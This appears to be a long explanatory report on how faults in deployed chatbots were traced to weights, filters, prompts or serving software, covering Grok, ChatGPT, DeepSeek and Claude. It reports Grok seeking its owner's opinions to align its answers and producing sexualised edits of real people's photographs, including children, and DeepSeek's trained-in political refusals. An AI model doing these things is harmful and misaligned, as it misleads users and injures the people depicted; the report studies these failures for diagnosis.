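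xAI came to much the same view. On 15 July it said that the model reasons that it has no opinions as an AI, but, knowing that xAI made it, searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". This puts the cause in the weights, with the search tool giving them a way to act on it.

xAI began the repair in the system prompt. By 13 July it had added a note saying that this behaviour was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later it added a line requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Its announcement that day, quoted by Willison (2025), described the prompt changes and promised "further adjustments as needed"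 but did not mention the model fix.

Changing the prompt first was sensible, but it does not remove the tendency from the model. A developer who uses the same model through the API, with a search tool and without xAI's new instruction, might still see the behavior.

The same announcement addressed an after-effect of the previous week's code fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. The fault of 7 July had ended, but a different model was now finding jokes about it in search results. xAI instructed Grok not to rely on outside sources for information about its own identity.

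### What the published prompts showed

Publishing prompts had been xAI's main promise after May, and it lets outsiders check some things. They can see when a line appeared or disappeared. They can give the model an old prompt and compare the answers, as the Times did. They can also compare the official text with what the chatbot recites, and when neither contains a suspicious instruction, as with Musk's opinions, they have a reason to look at the model.

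The July failure showed the main limitation of publishing prompts. The lines that xAI blamed were never in the published prompts, because code added them while the product was running. Willison noted that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to update the GitHub copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates would have prevented late or forgotten uploads, but they probably would not have exposed the July fault, since the prompt file itself was not the problem. To catch that fault, xAI would have had to record the complete text that reached the model, which on X includes other people's posts.

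A model's answers can also change while its prompt stays the same. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls as well.

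Some of Grok's prompts became public through its website rather than GitHub. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the site was exposing the instructions for several personas, including a "crazy conspiracist".

xAI probably stopped publishing its prompts after 18 November 2025. In September 2026, its GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, still showed that date as the last update to its collection of prompts. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI could instead have left every prompt unchanged for those ten months. Either way, outsiders had no newer text to examine when Grok's next failure began, about six weeks after the last update.

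### January 2026: edited photographs and uneven restrictions

In late December 2025, people on X began asking @grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. The bot posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson, in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

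The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children was extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Later accounts sometimes treat it as a count.

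xAI may have attributed the failure to the guardrail. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." But the model writes most of that account's posts, so it is not clear that a person at xAI wrote this one. At first, journalists who asked for an explanation got only the reply "legacy media lies".

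There is reason to doubt that a working safeguard had failed, as the word "lapse" suggests. Michigan Public (2026) reported that users had noticed in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in pictures when asked to on X, and that xAI added a "spicy mode" to the standalone app that summer. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI had removed the guardrails or never built them, and cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. If that is right, the product was working much as xAI had designed it, and the cause includes an application-layer decision to let anyone edit a stranger's photograph in public with a short request.

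In its first restriction, on 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users but did not change what kinds of images they could make. The number of images fell sharply, although Michigan Public found that non-paying users could still make a few bikini edits before seeing a prompt to subscribe.

On 14 January, X announced a broader restriction. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. In places where such pictures are illegal, X would also block users from generating them through the Grok account and "in Grok in X" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Over the following days, reporters' findings differed depending on where they looked.

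| Surface | The 14 January announcement | What reporters then found |
|---|---|---|
| The @grok account | Covered it everywhere for edits | It mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| The "Edit image" button on X | Did not name it; covered "Grok in X" where the images are illegal | Free users could still edit photographs on 15 January |
| Grok's own website and app | Did not mention them | Image editing was still open to free users on 15 January, and private sexual content about a week later |

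The Washington Times and the Associated Press ran the 15 January tests, and *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports the Associated Press's findings. The other results come from Conger and colleagues. Nine Reuters reporters later found that the chatbot still produced sexualised images of people after they had warned it that the subjects did not consent (Reuters, *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*).

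The January restrictions were probably filters or application rules that the company applied one surface at a time. The surfaces probably shared an image model, and retraining it would have changed the results on all of them. As with the shoe shop's leaked address, the choice of repair is weak evidence of the cause.

Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's platform months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A filter on new requests does not remove existing pictures, so hosting is a separate problem from generation.

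Malaysia and Indonesia quickly blocked Grok. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and continued it after X announced its changes. California opened an investigation on 14 January.

Ofcom's powers also differed between X and the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, including X. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it was investigating how such images had spread on X. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how they had developed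 and deployed Grok.

The European Commission had already sent X a request for information about the antisemitic posts of July on 19 September 2025, according to IT-Online. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

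## Blocked names in ChatGPT and political refusals in DeepSeek: filter or weights?

A refusal can come from a guardrail or from the model itself, and differences between surfaces help to trace it. When X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, for example, requests that failed on one surface still worked on another. In late 2024, outsiders used such differences to work out within about a week why ChatGPT could not write certain people's names. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, was a harder case because both its filters and its weights produced refusals.

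### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "David Mayer". It displayed an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users reported the same problem with Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

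Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the failures to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The best evidence was that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or in its Playground, a site where developers test models. Willison (2024) also wrote that the problem affected only the consumer apps. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid these names, developers should have seen some sign of it too.

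The way the replies failed also pointed to a filter. A model normally declines a request by writing a refusal, and the user can continue the conversation. ChatGPT's replies instead stopped with an error, whatever the user wanted the name for. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, ended a session by using a picture of a maths problem that had "David Mayer" in barely legible type. A filter that matches a string of characters would behave like this, because it ignores context.

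OpenAI partly confirmed this, telling The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". Another statement, quoted by Mind Matters, attributed the flag to internal privacy tools. By 3 December the company had unblocked "David Mayer", but the other names still produced errors, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported. Fixing one name but not the others is much more consistent with editing a blocklist than with retraining the model.

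OpenAI did not explain the other names. Ars Technica thought they probably came from complaints about false statements. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements in April 2023, after he threatened to sue. The model had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. But Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation and was not on the list, so the evidence for the filter is much stronger than the evidence for how OpenAI chose the names.

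### DeepSeek's two kinds of political answer

In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) put political questions to DeepSeek's chatbot in English and Chinese. When asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the chatbot wrote a 662-word analysis, deleted it seconds later and displayed "Let's talk about something else". Long English answers about Tibet and the camps in Xinjiang also disappeared within about two seconds. In Chinese, the chatbot gave Beijing's official position on Taiwan from the start, and the answer stayed on the screen. Its Chinese advice on what to eat in Taiwan also praised the traditional culture of the Chinese nation.

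In both the vanishing English answers and the ChatGPT errors, something intervened after the model had written its text. The Chinese answers were not removed, so their slant was already in the model's text and could have come from the weights or a hidden system prompt. Testers could check this by running R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, without the company's prompt or filters, because DeepSeek had published its weights.

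Some early checks of DeepSeek were misleading. Fortune (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro, which readily discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) stated that the censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally.

Fortune explained that R1 itself is too large for a laptop. It had tested a *distilled* model, a smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Distilled models have different weights from R1 and behave very differently on political topics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave all six distilled versions 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them. Finding no censorship in a distilled model is therefore almost no evidence about R1. *Bilingual Bias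 in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by citing the same research as evidence that R1's censorship passes to its distilled models.

Other journalists had found censorship in both the filter and the weights. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally* describes a Wired investigation in which the visible reasoning of a locally run version of DeepSeek included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution.

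### What the audits found in the weights

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 refused and other models answered. They took topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They then dropped any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, because many prompts about China are also requests for something harmful. An OpenAI model had refused about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an older collection.

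The researchers kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so the remaining 10,030 cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate. To measure one, they wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of those categories.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored replies the reasoning was empty. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock statement supporting the Chinese government's position, and in the rest it flatly refused to answer. The researchers report that this behaviour persists in the downloadable copy of R1, where DeepSeek's app filters don't apply.

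They also sent the prompts to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it censored about 13% of them. R1 was developed from V3, so the gap suggests that R1's later training added much of the behaviour. However, the comparison is biased in V3's favour because R1 had already failed on these prompts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured slant rather than refusal. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers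 and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI is not neutral, and the US commerce secretary used its results to announce that "American AI dominates". But Naseh and colleagues, who had no such stake, also found that the behaviour is in the weights. Testing a model only in English can miss most of the problem. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

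In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API, where the company's filters and the model's weights could both affect the answers. They asked it, mostly in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning discussed the topic, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of this happened with 20 control topics.

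The four errors clearly came from a filter. It is harder to tell whether the 72 evasive answers came from a filter or the weights. Qiu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's technical report does not make clear whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer. Counting keywords is also a rough measure, because a relevant answer can use other words.

These results seem to conflict with those of Naseh and colleagues. Both teams drew on China Digital Times, but one found that R1 usually skipped its reasoning on sensitive questions, while the other got on-topic reasoning for every request that returned anything. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, or the API may have handled them differently from a downloaded copy. Sending the same prompts to the API and a downloaded copy in the same week would probably show which explanation is right.

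### Telling a filter's block from a model's refusal

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found more direct evidence by recording the data sent between five Chinese chatbots and the user's browser. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times.

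The last message from DeepSeek's server gave the reason an answer had ended, which was "stop" for an ordinary answer and "content_filter" for one that a filter had cut off. By the time a filter acted, most of the answer had often reached the user's computer, and the web page removed it. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once. It reliably blocked "Who is the leader of China?", because a correct answer has to contain the name Xi Jinping.

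The model also refused some questions itself, and these refusals arrived as complete answers with no sign of a filter. It used a stock apology 36 times, ending "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Naseh and colleagues had recorded the same apology, word for word, from R1. Fixed wording is therefore poor evidence of a filter, even though it looks like a programmer wrote it.

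Consistency is also an unreliable guide to whether a refusal came from a filter or the model. Most of the services that blocked a question before the model saw it did so in all five runs. But of the 349 questions that triggered a block on the output, only 29 did so every time, because the model wrote new text in each run and some versions contained nothing the filter would block. The models' own refusals varied too, appearing in about three runs out of five on average.

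| What an outsider sees | What it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An answer appears, then vanishes or gives way to an error | A filter on the output | A lost connection can look similar |
| A filter code in the data sent to the browser | A filter | Some services, including Baidu's, send no explicit code |
| A refusal on one surface only | A layer outside the weights | The surfaces may use different model versions or system prompts |
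| A refusal from the same weights on an independent server | The weights | The new host may have its own filter, and hosts can also differ in quality |

A tester can easily mix up the layers, as *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) shows. The paper put questions about company reports to eight models from Chinese providers, and only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a lasting refusal. But R1, V3.1 and a later DeepSeek model, V3.2, all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The likely trigger was the report, which the software had supplied along with the question. The identical refusals suggest a shared filter. The paper recommends recording the route to a model along with its name, because a request that the vendor's own service would block can go through on an intermediary's server.

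*InfoOps Bench* (2026) could separate the layers for one newer model, Kimi K3. The model's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for prompts critical of China than for harmless political ones. Moonshot's API had rejected 55 of the 200 critical prompts with an error code. Those blocks could explain at most about 28 points of the gap, so the rest probably came from the model.

DeepSeek's newer models still treat China differently, but it is less certain which layer is responsible. In the same benchmark, V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless prompts and 18% of those critical of China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused 90.3% of items about China and 11.1% of those about foreign countries. Either a filter or the weights could produce gaps like these. In spring 2026, CAISI ran the weights of V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, on its own servers.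 This could have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but CAISI published results only on capability and cost.

### Who can act on the report

A report about a filter should go to whoever runs the product that contains it. Only OpenAI could unblock "David Mayer" in ChatGPT, and a company building on the API had nothing to fix. If DeepSeek's API caused the Moutai refusals, they should be reported to DeepSeek, and a bank that needed the answers could try the same weights on another host.

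A trained-in refusal reaches everyone who hosts or fine-tunes the weights, and Qiu and colleagues warn that users of products built on them may not know it is there. It can also spread through a small amount of training data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen, while its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed. A company that trains on another model's answers could therefore pick up this behaviour without noticing it in its usual benchmarks.

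The developer is the obvious party to tell about a fault in the weights, but DeepSeek may not regard these political refusals as a fault. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values". A refusal that follows DeepSeek's policy can still violate the policy of an American newspaper that has built a research tool on R1. The newspaper would probably do better to ask its host for a different model, or to have the weights retrained, than to report the refusal to DeepSeek.

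Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found none of R1's censorship patterns. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from such work that R1's censorship is not a surface layer that can be cleanly removed, but is not permanent either. But Perplexity's repair did not help people using the original weights, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Each host has to learn of the problem and decide whether to replace its copy.

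### Flaws behind a working filter

A filter can also hide a fault in the model. ChatGPT's name block was crude, but it presumably kept the app from repeating the false claim that Brian Hood had been convicted of bribery. The API had no such block, so a company that used it to build a background-checking tool might have received the false story without an error message. This is an inference, because the tests showed that the API would output the names but didn't show what it would output about the people. A developer who tried "Brian Hood" only in ChatGPT would not have discovered that risk.

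The same problem affects comparisons between models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It warned that the developer's API might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their outside classifiers on wherever the developer provided them, as they do for the public. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

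That is a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 or rent an American model. It does not show which developer trained its model more safely, because filters outside the model may account for part of the difference. CAISI had access to versions of some American models with those filters off, but used them only to measure capability. Most deployers cannot get such versions, so they cannot directly check what a closed model would do if its filter missed something.

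## Two periods of worse answers from Claude: first the servers, then the application

Users can tell that something has gone wrong when a name is blocked or an answer vanishes, but when answers just get worse, they can't be sure that anything has changed. If something has, they naturally suspect the model. Users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Each time, Anthropic found three separate faults, none of them in the model's weights.

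| Fault | Layer | Dates | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Serving stack | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on cloud hosts | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | Serving stack | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | Serving stack | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Application | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
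| Deleted reasoning | Application | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### August and September 2025: three faults in the servers

Anthropic offers Claude through its own apps and API, and through the cloud hosts Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each kind needs its own software adjustments. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, describes how that software had failed.

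The routing error began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming option that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. It may be because some methods of adapting a model to long inputs make it worse at short ones.

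The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's API. From 25 August, a feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone asking a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. A user could easily mistake these errors for the result of bad training.

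The compiler bug affected the step in which the server picks the next token, using the probabilities that the model's weights produce. Anthropic's servers use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. The server then picks at random among the remaining tokens, favouring the likelier ones. This stops it from picking any of the many unlikely tokens that would make no sense.

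The server therefore has to find the most likely tokens first. This is harder because the models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips. To save time, Anthropic used a fast approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs, could make the search drop the *most* likely token. Suppose the model gave "Paris" a 97% probability as the capital of France. If the search dropped "Paris", the server would have to choose from the tokens that shared the remaining 3%, and the user would see a much less likely answer instead of the right one.

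Anthropic had come close to finding this bug before. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when they set the randomness to zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could differ on which token was most likely. On 26 August 2025 the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed, but it had also been hiding the fault in the approximate search.

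With this bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on such things as which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on. But a short piece of code that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, according to Anthropic (2026), a Chinese translation of the full post. The code was the same on both, so this is strong evidence that the fault was in how it was translated for TPUs.

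The compiler's developers were the right people to fix the fault, and Anthropic worked with them. Anthropic also stopped depending on the faulty operation by switching to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient. As with a vulnerable software library, the cause was upstream, but a downstream company could protect its users by changing its own code.

### Why users on different hosts disagreed

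The corrupted output and the compiler bug did not reach the cloud hosts. The routing error did, at very different rates. Against 16% in Anthropic's worst hour, misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%, which is fewer than one request in 250,000. (The Vertex figure covers about three weeks, while the other two are peaks, so they aren't strictly comparable.)

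A programmer using Claude through Anthropic could therefore find that it had become much worse while a colleague using it through Vertex found nothing wrong, and both would be right.

People on the same host could disagree too, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there as well. The bad answers were therefore concentrated among some users, while others saw none. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic did not publish how many of them had only one and how many had a long run, so the 30% figure is little help in judging how bad the experience was for a typical affected user.

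The disagreement was confusing at the time, but it was also a clue. If the weights had deteriorated, Vertex users should have noticed as well. This inference assumes that every host ran the same weights, which outsiders could not check for a closed model like Claude. (They can check more when independent companies host public weights, as with Kimi K2.)

Users could do little except change host or model. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September. It reports finishing the rollout on its own platform and Vertex by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September.

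It is less clear who did what on Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it runs the models in accounts their developers cannot enter and does not share customers' prompts or answers with those developers. Presumably Anthropic supplied the corrected software and Amazon installed it, but neither company has described the handover. A Bedrock customer who got a strange answer would have had to report it to Amazon or send the conversation to Anthropic themselves.

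Such a customer could also have been misled about when the problem ended. On 9 September Anthropic announced on its status page that it had resolved the routing error. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists only the company's own services as affected, and the fix for Bedrock was not complete until 18 September.

### March and April 2026: three changes around the model

The second period began with a change to the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it answers, and the application sends that choice to the API with each request. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. Anthropic set the default to "high" when it launched Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and on 4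 March the company lowered the default to "medium".

Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

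Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) said that a dialog had told users about the new default and let them opt out. One developer replied that they had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day's work.

In this case the application worked as Anthropic had designed it, and Anthropic later called the design the wrong tradeoff. The company maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may well be true of the weights, but it had knowingly set the product to a slightly less capable level. Users could undo this change without waiting for a fix by setting the effort back to high.

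The reasoning was deleted because of a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a long pause, the servers discard that copy and must reprocess the whole conversation. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing with a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour.

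Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude continued to edit files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd choices of tools. If someone sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the application dropped even the reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

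On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the line four days later because it had hurt the quality of the code.

The changes also affected Claude Cowork, a similar assistant for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents. Some of those developers may have unknowingly passed the faults on to their own users. The API was unaffected. Claude Code sends requests to the API, so developers who wrote their own requests were using the same weights and servers without the faulty parts. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's API had the same problems as its apps, and the problems varied by host.

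Willison (2026) accepted that the models "were not to blame" and placed the faults in the Claude Code "harness", the software around the model. But Anthropic published no measurements to support its claim that the API was unaffected.

### What the 3% drop showed

On 16 April the model and the prompt changed together. Someone who used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 15 April and with Opus 4.7 two days later could not have known which change caused any difference.

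Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to isolate their effects, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The older model's result helps identify the cause. If only Opus 4.7 had done worse, either the new line in the prompt or the new weights could plausibly have been responsible. The new model might simply have been worse, or its habit of writing at length might have made a word limit unusually damaging. But Opus 4.6, which had been in use since February and did not have the new weights, also did worse under the changed prompt. Because the ablation compared each model with itself, the difference must come from the prompt.

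This is better evidence than xAI gave for the instructions it blamed in July 2025, because Anthropic published a figure and tested two models. It is still thin, partly because Anthropic did not say how many times it ran the evaluation or whether the 3% fall is relative or in percentage points. Engineers who test many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance, although the same drop on two models makes chance less likely. The two models are also closely related, so the same limit might have hurt another company's model less.

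Anthropic added that the line was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line at a time can miss such combinations, because a line may be harmful only alongside another.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a user who disputed that the repair was complete. This user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract five bad habits that they blamed on the prompt and the model's training. InfoQ goes too far in treating the script's success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, because the script addressed five problems at once and the user blamed training for some of the trouble. The remaining instructions may also have been general requests for concision, without the word limits that Anthropic tested.

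InfoQ also mentions a complaint, not covered in Anthropic's post, that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect and shows this only in its detailed logs. A user who has selected Opus may therefore be judging work that Opus did not do. In that case, the weights would differ because the application had chosen another model.

### Why it took weeks to find the faults

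In both periods, Anthropic found overlapping faults that explained only some of the complaints. The first announcement in 2025 concerned Opus 4.1, which had given worse answers for 56.5 hours from 25 August. Anthropic attributed this to an update to the software that runs its models, and said it had withdrawn the update for Opus 4.1 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison found the announcement notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic then discovered that Opus 4 had the same problem, and Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output until 2 September. The company reported two more faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September.

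The load-balancing change of 29 August was especially easy to overlook. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the change was routine and the routing error causing them was more than three weeks old. Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes to its servers.

Much the same happened in 2026. In early April, Cherny answered a user's detailed analysis, which claimed that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February. He pointed to a February update that let the model decide how long to think, and to the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March. The bug that deleted old reasoning was active at the time, but he did not mention it, probably because the team had not yet found it.

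Cherny also thought that the application had skewed the analysis. Since February, Claude Code had neither shown the model's reasoning on screen nor saved it in the transcripts on users' computers. Someone studying the transcripts might conclude that the model was thinking less when the application was only recording less. He was apparently replying to Stella Laurenzo, whose audit, InfoQ reports, covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it first. Hidden reasoning could not by itself explain that shift, because tool calls record what the model did.

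Anthropic's later explanation supports much of what Laurenzo described, but not her timing. The earliest fault Anthropic reported dates from 4 March, so it cannot explain a decline in February. The new way of allocating reasoning might have caused that decline, or the missing transcripts might have made it look as if there was one.

The bug was hard for Anthropic's staff to notice. Many used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. Even when engineers tested the public version, an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Code reviews and automated tests had also missed the bug, partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

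When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own review tool, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 needed access to other parts of the code, which an outsider would not have had.

The evaluations missed the faults in both periods. In 2025 this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a server could corrupt a few tokens without changing the final score. In 2026 the length limit passed several weeks of testing before its release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack basic automated tests. His criticism applies more to the compiler bug, because losing the most likely token is a definite error that a small test can detect, than to the routing error, where each server may have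 been working as configured.

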